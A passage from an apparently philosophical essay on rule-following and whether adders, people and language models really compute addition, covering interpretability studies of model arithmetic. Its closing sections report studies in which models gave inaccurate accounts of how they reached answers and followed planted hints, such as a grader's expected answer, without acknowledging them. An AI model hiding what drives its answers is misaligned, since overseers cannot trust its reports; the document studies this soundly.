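Some philosophers have drawn a much more extreme conclusion from the freedom to choose labels. In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program.

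Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who helped invent functionalism and later turned against it, offered a proof of a similar claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Over four seconds, a rock can be matched to a program that only switches between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it is always warming or cooling slightly and exchanging energy with its surroundings. If "A" names all the states it passes through in the first and third seconds, and "B" names those of the second and fourth, then the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the program requires. Grouping the rock's states differently can match it to any other program of this simple kind.

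If Putnam and Searle were right, it would be pointless to ask whether an adder really adds, because the table it stands on would add just as well. David Chalmers answered them in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). A program specifies what comes next for each state and each possible input, including those that never arise. An adder that has just given 125 for 68 + 57 would have given 126 if you had typed 58 instead of 57. Putnam's labels for a rock's states only describe what the rock did. Had it been a little warmer at the start, it would have passed through different states, which had no labels.

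Chalmers saw that this test wasn't quite strict enough. Clever labelling can make an object pass it for any simple program that takes no input, as long as the object contains something that keeps time and something like a dial that can start in different positions. The states of a program usually have parts, such as the digits of a number, so he added the requirement that distinct parts of the object correspond to them and affect one another in the right way. An adder has a separate wire for each digit and each carry, while a rock has no comparable parts.

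Chalmers's conditions seem to rule out the rock and the wall, and Searle admitted that a stricter definition of computation could probably do so. He thought it more important that nothing is a 0 or a 1 unless somebody treats it as one. Chalmers's conditions don't answer that point, because the AND reading and the OR reading of a gate both satisfy them. Chalmers accepts that one object can run several programs at once and denies only that it runs all of them. That is enough for his view that minds depend on the pattern of causes in a system, which stays the same whichever voltage we call 1, but it doesn't satisfy Ross, who holds that an act of adding excludes every rival function.

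### Sums beyond the machine's reach

The facts about what an adder would do rule out quus in its original form, but they don't obviously rule out a version that departs from addition only for numbers too long for the machine, or for Hilda, ever to handle. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that even ordinary objects have dispositions that cover endlessly many situations. A fragile glass would break if you struck it here or there, at this angle or that one, or on a planet near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Blackburn suggested that what Hilda means by "+" similarly covers the enormous sums, because the procedures she is disposed to use would give the right answers if she could go on repeating them.

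Boghossian thinks the comparison between Hilda and the glass fails. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass. But we have to turn Hilda into a different kind of creature to imagine her doing a sum that would take a brain the size of the universe, and we have no idea what such a creature would say. Kripke remarked that if someone stuffed extra matter into his brain, he might go mad or start following a rule like quus. Even if we knew what the creature would say, it might not be relevant, just as a Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a Bentley at full speed even if it could with the power of a Ferrari.

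C. B. Martin and John Heil tried to avoid this by separating Hilda's ability to add from her ability to take in numbers. In their view, she is already prepared to add numbers of any size but can't take in the very large ones. Boghossian explains the idea with Turing's machine, where the table of instructions, not the length of the tape, determines which function the machine computes. If some part of Hilda's brain does the job of the table, it shouldn't matter that this part is small. Boghossian answers that this part won't last forever either. At some point it will break down instead of giving an answer, and the original problem returns.

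Martin and Heil also noted that something can have a disposition that never shows. A glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile, although it won't break if you drop it. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird replied that Hilda's limits, unlike the packing, are internal.

The serial adder seems better placed than Hilda here. Its tape is outside it, and a longer tape doesn't make it a more powerful machine, so the Volkswagen is a poor comparison. We only have to imagine that its one cell keeps working as it does now, as we did with the glass, which would otherwise have decayed on the way to Alpha Centauri. If the glass has a disposition to break there, I see no good reason to deny that the adder has a disposition to add numbers of any length.

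Boghossian can still ask why the wire's normal condition should be lasting rather than wearing out. But that question is about which dispositions set the standard, and it doesn't show that the adder lacks the disposition.

### Which dispositions set the standard

The American philosopher Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that someone means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her thinking in general, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition must also be stable, so that the proportion of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as she does more sums. Warren states these conditions without using the idea of meaning, so he can use them to explain meaning without circularity.

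The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hilda might satisfy all this and still mean something like quus, in which case she would calmly and reliably give the wrong answers. To exclude this, Warren would have to count a situation as normal only if she means addition in it. The objection doesn't seem quite fair, because on Warren's theory meaning addition is just having the right dispositions. Smith is a more serious problem, because he fails to carry even when he is sober and well rested. He stably answers 28 to 19 + 19, so on Warren's account he appears to mean whatever function fits his answers. The same problem arises for a calculator that left the factory with a broken carry circuit. When Intel's Pentium chip turned out in 1994 to divide some numbers wrongly, people called it a fault because of what Intel had meant the chip to do.

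Boghossian has two more objections to identifying meaning with dispositions. One is that the best conditions for doing arithmetic vary from creature to creature. Quiet and a good night's sleep help people, but Jabba the Hutt might add best when he is tired and surrounded by noise, and he could still mean addition. The other is that Hilda is disposed to say "125" partly because she means addition, and a disposition can't explain itself. This second objection doesn't apply to the view that the adder computes addition because of its wiring, since the wiring explains why it is disposed to give 125.

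The obvious way to identify errors is to compare what a machine does with its purpose. A designer's purpose works well as the standard for a calculator, but we would then have to explain where the designer's own standards come from. Some philosophers look to evolution for purposes that nobody intended. A heart that stops is failing, even though no one designed it, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. *Millikan, Meaning, and Minimalism* describes the American philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, in which biological purpose is central, as a comprehensive naturalised account of content.

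Feser borrows an objection to this from Putnam. Suppose that some structure in dogs' brains evolved because it helped them to get meat. A dog would be just as satisfied with vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted like meat, so we could equally well say that the structure evolved to detect meat or to detect anything edible with that smell and taste. Boghossian objects that sums too large for any creature to do never affected which creatures survived, so natural selection can't have favoured addition over a function that differs from it only on those sums. Natural selection also probably had little to do with column addition, which people learn at school. The purposes of Smith's teachers are probably more relevant to his 28 than natural selection is.

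### Going on in the same way

The American philosopher David Lewis had a simpler idea. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. Since nothing in Hilda amounts to an intention to do something different, she means addition. To defend this, Lewis had to say that some ways of going on really are more alike than others. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, with electric charge among the most natural. The more natural a property is, the better a candidate it is for what someone means. Quadding, he wrote, is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or" and addition's does not.

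The adder supports Lewis to some extent. A machine that quadds at 57 needs a detector and a switch, so the difference between going on in the same way and doing something else is in the hardware, not only in how we describe it. But Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties such as charge and mathematical functions. There is also no detector to look for when the sums are so large that the machine would wear out before reaching them.

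According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Shaw has defended a version of the idea that relies on our everyday notions of regularity rather than Lewis's scale of natural properties. On his view, we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of the uses of "+" that are clearly good. Another objection is that people know what they mean without working out which function is the most natural or regular. This is true but may not matter much, since people could also recognise water before they knew any chemistry.

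Naturalness is quite a good reason to rule out rival functions that differ from addition only for numbers no machine or person will ever reach. But it deals badly with mistakes, because adding without carrying is at least as regular as adding properly. Regularity alone would make Smith a reliable user of a different function. Shaw helps by beginning with the uses that are clearly good, but somebody has to sort the good uses from the bad. Smith might do this himself when he checks his work, or the people who taught him might do it. For a calculator, we normally do it. Purpose and naturalness therefore seem to work better together than alone, because people's purposes can make 28 a mistake and naturalness can extend the standard to sums that nobody has thought about. Boghossian would deny that even this is enough for perfectly determinate meaning.

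### Dillard and Feser on facts and evidence

Dillard's other main objection in 2011 was that Ross had confused what the physical facts are with what we can work out from them. Perhaps we can't tell from a machine's behaviour which function it computes, but there could still be a fact about which one it is. Feser replied that Kripke and Ross both say explicitly that their claims are about the facts, not just what we can know. Kripke writes that "not even what an omniscient God would know" could establish whether he meant plus or quus.

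Whether God could tell which function a machine computes depends on which facts God has. If God has only a list of past outputs, Dillard is right, because the list leaves out the wiring. A God who could see the circuit would know that it had no detector for 57 and no clock. But in Stabler's example, even knowing everything about the wire wouldn't tell God whether it was a bad connection or a good fuse, because that depends on facts about the electrician.

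Dillard also asked how physical processes could be indeterminate on Ross's own Aristotelian view, in which things have powers to produce particular effects, as a match has a power to produce flame and heat. Feser answered partly by claiming that material things only approximate pure forms, but this has little force against a digital adder. He also said that a power can be directed at something without being directed at it under one definite concept, as when a dog looks at its food. This point is stronger, but it concerns what the dog thinks about its food, not what happens in its body.

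Dillard's remaining objection was that someone could deny that thoughts are determinate and settle for Kripke's sceptical solution. Feser again replied that if thoughts were not determinate, nobody could reason validly.

In his 2014 reply to Feser, Dillard invented a biological version of quus. Mitosis is the kind of cell division in which each new nucleus gets an exact copy of the original chromosomes. "Schmitosis" is the same for a huge number of divisions, after which the new nuclei get an entirely different set. Everything a line of cells has ever done could fit both descriptions. Still, nobody concludes that the cells weren't really undergoing mitosis, or that mitosis must involve something immaterial. Dillard thought we should say the same about thinking.

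Feser was willing to agree, at least for the sake of argument, that mitosis is physical even if we can't reduce it to lower-level facts. But he denied that this makes the gap between the levels merely a gap in our knowledge. Aristotelians believe the material world has real divisions, such as the one between living and non-living things. His main answer was that the example is irrelevant, because Ross's argument is about whether there is a fact as to what something means, and mitosis doesn't mean anything.

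With that answer, Feser concedes more than he admits. If cells can definitely be undergoing mitosis even though everything they do also fits schmitosis, then a process can be definite even though its results fit two descriptions. An adder's carrying from one column to the next could be just as definite. Yet Ross's main reason for saying that a machine doesn't add was that its outputs fit two functions, and he applied similar reasoning to falling bodies, which, like cells, don't mean anything. This leaves only the claim that nothing physical makes voltages stand for numbers or makes some outputs mistakes. Searle says almost the same about computers without concluding that thought is immaterial.

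### What follows if the indeterminacy is real

Suppose the physical facts, including facts about history, purpose and surroundings, leave open whether Hilda means addition or some distant rival. Ross would say that she definitely adds, so her adding isn't wholly physical. This conclusion follows only if her adding has to exclude every rival, including rivals that would never make a difference to anything anyone did.

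Boghossian concludes more cautiously that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. So either meaning is indeterminate or something other than natural facts helps to fix it. His main target is the view that meaning supervenes on the physical, so that there can't be a difference in meaning without a physical difference. If he is right and meaning is determinate, two people could in principle be physically identical, with physically identical surroundings and histories, while one meant addition and the other meant something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Anandi Hattiangadi (2024) also argues that intentionality, the property of being about something, doesn't supervene on the physical. Both conclusions require only some further fact about meaning that the physical facts don't fix. They don't require an immortal soul, or even the kind of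 intellect Aquinas described.

One reply is that explanations have to stop somewhere. Perhaps certain dispositions simply fix one meaning rather than another, with no further explanation of how. Boghossian, who credits Paul Horwich with an argument along these lines, accepts that explanations come to an end but thinks we can sometimes see that a proposed stopping place is wrong. His example is the theory that an exact but undiscoverable number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. He agrees with critics who find it incredible that our loose use of "bald" could fix such a number. The comparison is less convincing for addition, because it is the only candidate that treats large numbers in the same way as small ones, whereas no number of hairs near the borderline seems better than the others.

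Even if the indeterminacy is real, it doesn't immediately follow that nobody means anything by any word, as Kripke's sceptic concludes. Hilda's dispositions rule out multiplication, subtraction and the original quus, and leave open only functions that agree with addition on every sum she could ever do. She could mean something slightly imprecise by "+", as people do by "bald". Ross would answer that nobody who reasons with imprecise thoughts ever reasons validly, but that may be too quick. Suppose that what Hilda means by "if" is open between two readings that differ only for premises of more than a billion words. Her inference from the lamp's being on to the current's flowing leads from true premises to a true conclusion on both readings. But on one reading the inference follows a pattern that sometimes fails, so it has a valid form only on the other. Anyone who accepts this kind of indeterminacy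 has to decide whether such inferences can still be valid. The easiest way to allow that is to count an inference as valid if its form is reliable for every premise the reasoner could understand. Ross would call that an approximation to validity, and by the standard definition he would be right.

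## How people and language models calculate

Psychologists have found that people use several methods to add, often switching between them from one sum to the next, and that a person can carry out a method without grasping why it works. Philosophers who compare Hilda with a calculator, however, tend to imagine that she always uses the column method she learnt at school. Researchers have begun to trace how neural networks do arithmetic, and the methods they have found differ from both the column method and the circuit of an electronic adder.

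### How children add

For *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Robert Siegler gave simple sums to children from kindergarten to second grade and asked after each one how they had got the answer. Some answers came from memory and others from counting, either from 1 or, with fewer steps, from the larger number, so that a child solved 3 + 9 by counting "ten, eleven, twelve". Children also broke sums into easier ones, such as treating 9 + 6 as 10 + 5. They counted on from the larger number for 36% of answers and used memory for 35%, and almost every child used at least two methods.

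Earlier psychologists had concluded that young children always add by counting on from the larger number, because their answers take longer as the smaller number grows. Siegler's average response times showed the same pattern, even though the children he studied had counted on in little more than a third of cases. He saw that they used a mixture of methods only when he separated the answers by method. So an account of how children add can fit their correct answers and reaction times and still be wrong in most cases.

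Adults mix methods too. *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition* (LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz, 1996) found that university students reported remembering the answer to only about 70% of single-digit sums. They worked out most of the others by counting or by using a sum they knew better.

### Subtraction with a faulty rule

Suppose a pupil writes 145 as the answer to 253 − 118, which is really 135. This could be a careless slip, or she may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in every column, whichever was on top. That gives 8 − 3 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4, and then 2 − 1 = 1. If she used that method, she will also write 36 for 62 − 38, which is really 24.

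In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called such faulty procedures bugs. They broke subtraction into small skills, wrote a program that could replace any of them with a faulty version, and compared its answers with the test papers of more than 1,300 pupils in Nicaragua. Taking the smaller digit from the larger was one of the most common bugs. Another produced 103 − 45 = 158. The pupil borrows from the 0 by changing it to a 9, as she was taught, but forgets to take 1 from the hundreds column. Brown and Burton concluded that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

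The pupil who writes 145 resembles someone who has learnt quus. Her rule agrees with subtraction whenever no column needs borrowing, so she gets 68 − 57 right, and a teacher who set only sums like that would never notice her mistake. Unlike quus, bugs are easy to expose with the right question. They are also less stable than the example suggests. In *Bugs Are Not Enough*, Kurt VanLehn (1982) found that many pupils switched from one bug to another between tests or even within a test, apparently because they improvised when they got stuck.

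A pupil who subtracts 45 from 103 and writes 158 has ended up with more than she started with. If she connected the written numbers with taking 45 marbles from a heap of 103, she would probably check her answer. But she can follow her procedure without making that connection, as a calculator does.

### Facts without concepts and concepts without facts

Brain damage can impair a person's memory for arithmetic facts while leaving their understanding of arithmetic largely intact. *Concepts and Facts in Calculation* (Hittmair-Delazer, Semenza and Denes, 1994) describes a patient, BE, who could no longer recall many multiplication facts but could often work them out from the ones he still remembered. Someone who has forgotten 6 × 7, for example, can double 3 × 7, which requires knowing that six sevens are twice three sevens. *Impaired Arithmetic Facts but Intact Conceptual Knowledge* (Hittmair-Delazer,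 Sailer and Benke, 1995) describes another patient, who failed at very simple calculations but could still handle algebra. He could tell, for instance, that d/c + a is not in general equal to (d + a)/(c + a).

The opposite pattern also occurs. *Arithmetic Facts without Meaning* (Delazer and Benke, 1997) describes JG, a woman with a tumour in the left parietal lobe. She could still recall many answers from the multiplication table, but she no longer understood basic principles of arithmetic and couldn't work out the answers she had forgotten.

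Single cases need some caution because no two brain injuries are alike, and the researchers had little record of how well these patients calculated before. Still, losses in both directions are hard to explain if knowing arithmetic facts and understanding them are one ability. The cases don't show that understanding is something other than procedure, since BE showed his understanding by carrying out further steps. JG's loss doesn't refute Ross either, because he allows that thinking may need a physical medium. Her case does show that a person can say "56" when asked for 7 × 8 without much of the understanding that Ross thinks real calculation requires.

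Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, found a subtler separation in healthy children, between the method they used and the method they reported. The researchers gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, which can be solved by adding and then subtracting, or by noticing that the 24s cancel. The shortcut takes a child a few seconds at most, and the full calculation usually takes much longer, so the researchers could tell from the time which method a child had used. They also asked after each problem how the child had solved it. Nearly nine in ten children began giving fast answers while still saying that they had added and subtracted. Most of them reported the shortcut soon afterwards.

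Some of these children may have known about the shortcut and thought they were supposed to describe the full calculation. But the pattern suggests that people can start using a good method before they can report it, and that their accounts of how they calculated are not always right.

### A network that adds on a clock

The clearest case of a neural network learning a general method for arithmetic comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained only on addition modulo a fixed number. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so a network could memorise them.

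Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that the network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums the researchers had held back from training. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the held-back sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. Picture a clock face with 113 hours. To add 55 and 71, you turn the hand 55 steps and then another 71, and it passes the top once and stops at 13. The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of an angle, and combines two angles by rules from school trigonometry, such as:

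cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The network then scores every possible answer by how close it lies to the hand. One clock isn't precise enough, because if the right answer, 13, scores 1, its neighbour 12 scores 0.998. So the network uses several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. Suppose the hand of a second clock turns 20 times as fast. On that clock 12 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998, because 17 steps at that speed bring the hand almost back to where it was. On the slow clock 30 scores only 0.59. If you add the two scores, 13 gets 2.00, 30 gets 1.58 and 12 gets 1.44. The network that Beckmann and Queloz describe combined five speeds.

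To check that the network depended on this mechanism, the researchers removed parts of the mechanism and measured how the network's answers changed. They also tracked the mechanism through training and found that the jump was less sudden than it looked. The network memorised first, then gradually built the clocks, and finally lost the memorised answers. Training included a penalty for large internal numbers, which favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers.

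*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings had produced different circuits for the same task, but argues that these circuits share an algorithm at a more abstract level. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the finding to modular multiplication, where earlier researchers had seen no clear method. A network that can add on a clock can also multiply, because numbers written as powers of the same base can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 times 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

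### Circles and rules of thumb in language models

Language models aren't trained only on sums, so they could easily handle sums differently from models that are. Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) tested three language models, each with six to eight billion adjustable numbers, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, the oldest, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

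Researchers found that a number's position on a line and on four circles describes the models' internal representation of it well. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In 68 + 57, for example, 68 sits at 8 on the circle of 10 and 57 sits at 7. Adding these positions gives 15, which wraps around to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle of 100, the sum wraps around to 25. The line gives the rough size, which distinguishes 125 from 25.

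To test whether GPT-J uses these positions, the researchers ran it on a different sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with one built only from the line and circles of the original number, and measured how much the original answer's score rose. It rose by 7.2 at best, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the whole original state, which is good evidence that the circles matter for addition. But they couldn't find the step that combines two numbers' circles into the circles for the sum, and they say the models may combine this method with others.

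Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two versions of Llama3. They found that many individual neurons, the small units inside a network, responded to simple patterns. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron favours every answer between 150 and 180. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. If one rule of thumb favoured answers from 150 to 180, another favoured answers that end in 8, and a third favoured answers below 165, only 158 would satisfy all three, even though none of them does the subtraction.

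About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's correct answers, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to rules of thumb. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell much less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

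The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 will respond to every answer with a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would count that as a heuristic. Such neurons might do some of the combining that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. The accounts differ mainly on whether the parts belong to one organised method. A bag of heuristics lacks the generality of column addition, but it is still a procedure in the broad sense, because the network carries out a fixed series of multiplications and additions that require no insight.

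### Claude and 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers 36 + 59. They found separate paths running at the same time. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at about 92. Another works out the last digit, because the model has in effect memorised that a 6 and a 9 give a 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

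The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Those steps do give 95, but they aren't how the model got there. The researchers suggest that the model learnt to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learnt to do them through a separate process that left it nothing to report. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so we can learn little from it about working that a model writes out first and then uses.

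The children in Siegler and Stern's experiment also described a full calculation that they hadn't done, but most of them described their actual method after using it a few more times. Claude described a textbook method that it may never use when it answers in one word. Adults asked how they add 36 and 59 often describe carrying too, and nobody can trace their brain activity in comparable detail to check whether they are right.

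The model also uses the last-digit path outside written sums. The part that responds to a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for a 9 and a 9, the model wrote 1998. JG's multiplication facts, by contrast, seem to have been cut off from almost everything else she knew about numbers.

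### Carrying from left to right

None of these studies examined a model released in 2026. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent detailed test, used Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with about four billion parameters. The model was given 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, which are too long for the tricks that work on 36 + 59.

Qwen3-4B handles each digit separately and writes its answer from left to right. A pupil who adds in columns starts on the right so that she knows each carry when she needs it. The model has to allow for the carry before it has written any of the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. For the hundreds column, Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The whole-number part, 1, is the true carry. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the first digit of the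 answer, 651, is 6.

They propose that the model estimates this quantity with a small random error and then rounds it down. An error of 0.05 doesn't affect the carry when the potential is 1.51, but it can change the carry when the potential is close to a whole number. In 132 + 243 + 524 = 899, the tens and the ones each add up to 9, so the potential is 0.99 and the carry is 0. If the model estimated 1.01, it would carry 1 and start its answer with a 9 instead of an 8. In the experiment, most mistakes were indeed off by one, and they clustered where the potential was close to a whole number.

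When the model wrote the wrong digit, the right one could often still be recovered from its internal state. Wen and colleagues trained simple programs, called probes, to read quantities from that state. They compared the probes' readings with the digit the model was about to write and replaced the digit when the two disagreed, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%, so the carry was the main difficulty. However, a probe trained on correct answers might do part of the calculation itself. The researchers also pushed the internal state towards a higher carry and saw the written digit change, which is better evidence that the model uses the quantities the probes read.

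Feser's claim that material things only approximate functions fits Qwen3-4B better than it fits an electronic adder. The adder either carries or doesn't, while Qwen3-4B appears to estimate how close each column comes to needing a carry. Its mistakes are also less predictable than Smith's. Smith never carries, so you can predict that he will answer 28 for 19 + 19, but you can predict only that the model is more likely to get some sums wrong than others. In that respect it is more like a competent person adding in her head.

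The evidence so far doesn't support a single account of how language models do arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding "remains open". Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models of different sizes learn different methods, so the largest current models may not add the way these smaller ones do.

### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think evidence of this kind lets us replace the question "Does it understand?" with more precise ones. They think understanding is grasping connections, and they distinguish three grades of it by what is connected.

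Conceptual understanding links different representations of the same thing. A model has a conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge if a single internal feature responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions of it in various languages and to photographs of it. Researchers also have to show that the feature responds strongly only to that bridge and affects what the model does. Anthropic's researchers found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model responded that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

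State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and, at its best, keeping track of those facts as they change. The main example is a small model trained only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many pieces. Researchers could use probes to read the state of all 64 squares from inside the model. When they altered the internal record of a square, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

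Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The evidence for it is a compact circuit that computes the answers to a whole class of problems, including ones that were not in the model's training data. Beckmann and Queloz's best example is a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network replaced thousands of memorised sums with one method.

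It seems too generous to count the clock network as understanding modular addition. An electronic adder also has a compact circuit that covers every sum it can hold, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned its method by itself, while engineers designed the adder's circuit. But a pupil who invents a method by trial and error may understand it no better than one who learned it from a teacher. Beckmann and Queloz could also answer that the grades of understanding build on one another, and that the adder has no concepts. But then the clock network is a doubtful example too, because it was trained only on modular sums and has nothing to connect them to.

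The studies of people suggest a better test. BE showed his grasp of multiplication when he used facts he knew to work out ones he had lost, and the second-graders showed their grasp of subtraction when they stopped calculating 18 + 24 − 24. Researchers could look for a part of a language model that represents undoing an addition, check that it is active in sums, algebra and stories about marbles, and see whether removing it makes the model accept wrong answers such as 103 − 45 = 158. The journal example is a small step in this direction.

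Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some very shallow, that run in parallel with little central control. They don't claim that models usually work by principles. In their example of deductive arguments, researchers have found a circuit that tracks whether an argument has a valid form, but mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can outweigh it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion is implausible, such as that some apples are institutions.

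People make this mistake as well. *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) found that students accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts, but think people can notice and override them, and that people also look for a few principles to explain many facts. That is true of people at their best, but the pupil who wrote 158 did neither of these things.

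Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish rules that a model learnt in training from rules that it works out on the spot, and say that models are weaker at the latter. Their evidence comes from ARC, a set of puzzles that involve inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Scores have risen a great deal since the early tests. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles. High scores don't show how a model found the rules, and Beckmann and Queloz's approach requires examining the model's internal workings to find out.

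### What looking inside can settle

Researchers can use these methods to find out which procedure a system uses and how far it extends. The clock network's method covers all 12,769 of its sums. The rules of thumb in Llama3-8B cover answers up to 1,000, because Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers that the model handles as single units. Neither study shows how the same procedures would handle longer numbers.

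This matters for the reply that adding means going on in the same way. The adder can do that because it has one small table. A collection of rules about particular ranges has no such table, so there may be no fact about how it would continue beyond those ranges. The reply therefore works less well for a language model that answers in one step than for a pocket calculator. It works better for a model that writes out column addition, because the written digits serve as the clerk's squared paper. Similarly, Hilda remembers some small sums and reconstructs others, but her pencil-and-paper method is what lets her add numbers she has never seen.

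No tracing experiment could show whether a network's addition has the determinate form that Ross requires, because he would treat even a complete wiring diagram of Claude as one more physical description. The diagram could rule out some rival functions, as it does for the adder. But Nikankin and colleagues had to know that 226 − 68 is 158 to count an answer as correct, and Wen and colleagues had to know the true carry to call a different one a slip. In both cases the researchers supplied the standard of correctness, as Smith's teacher does when marking his 28 wrong.

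Brown and Burton could identify the faulty rule a pupil was using, and Delazer and her colleagues could identify the abilities a patient had lost, but these results don't bear on whether anyone's thinking excludes every rival to addition either. If neuroscientists could one day trace Hilda's brain as closely as Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku, they might find that she also works out the rough size and the last digit of a sum separately. Ross would say that her adding was still more than that process, and he would have to rely on his argument rather than their results to deny that the same is true of the model.

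## Whether a written trace shows how the answer was reached

Many language models now write out their working before they answer. This reasoning trace can run to several pages for a hard problem, and it usually reads like a person thinking aloud. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59, a trace comes before the answer, and the model processes the text so far each time it adds a word, much as Turing's forgetful clerk reads the note he left himself. The trace can therefore help produce the answer, but it could still contain bad reasoning or leave out the real reason for the answer.

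### Three pupils and one subtraction

Suppose three pupils have to work out 253 − 118, which is 135. Anna copies 135 from her neighbour and then writes correct column working underneath, because the teacher wants to see it. Ben takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, writes down each step and gets 145. Clara also gets 145 at first, but she sees that her neighbour has 135, so she tries again, borrows from the tens and gets 135. She hands in only the second attempt.

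Ben's working is wrong, but it produced his answer and shows exactly how he got it. Anna's is right, but she didn't use it to get her answer. Clara's is also right, and she wouldn't have handed in 135 without finding a way to reach it. But her working doesn't show that she tried again because of her neighbour's paper.

With a language model, too, we have to ask separately whether a trace is a valid argument, whether it helped cause the answer, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the answer. Researchers can often check validity by reading the trace, as a teacher does, but they need experiments to answer the other two questions.

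### Planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint towards one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Different hints said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that the automatic grader expected it, or that someone had found it by breaking into the answer database. Young counted a hint as successful when the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. This happened 10,276 times, and the trace acknowledged the hint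 in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly linked to model size.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. So neither percentage measures how faithful R1's traces are in general. The acknowledgment rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for the break-in but only 35.5% for the earlier conversation. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved logic puzzles and mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

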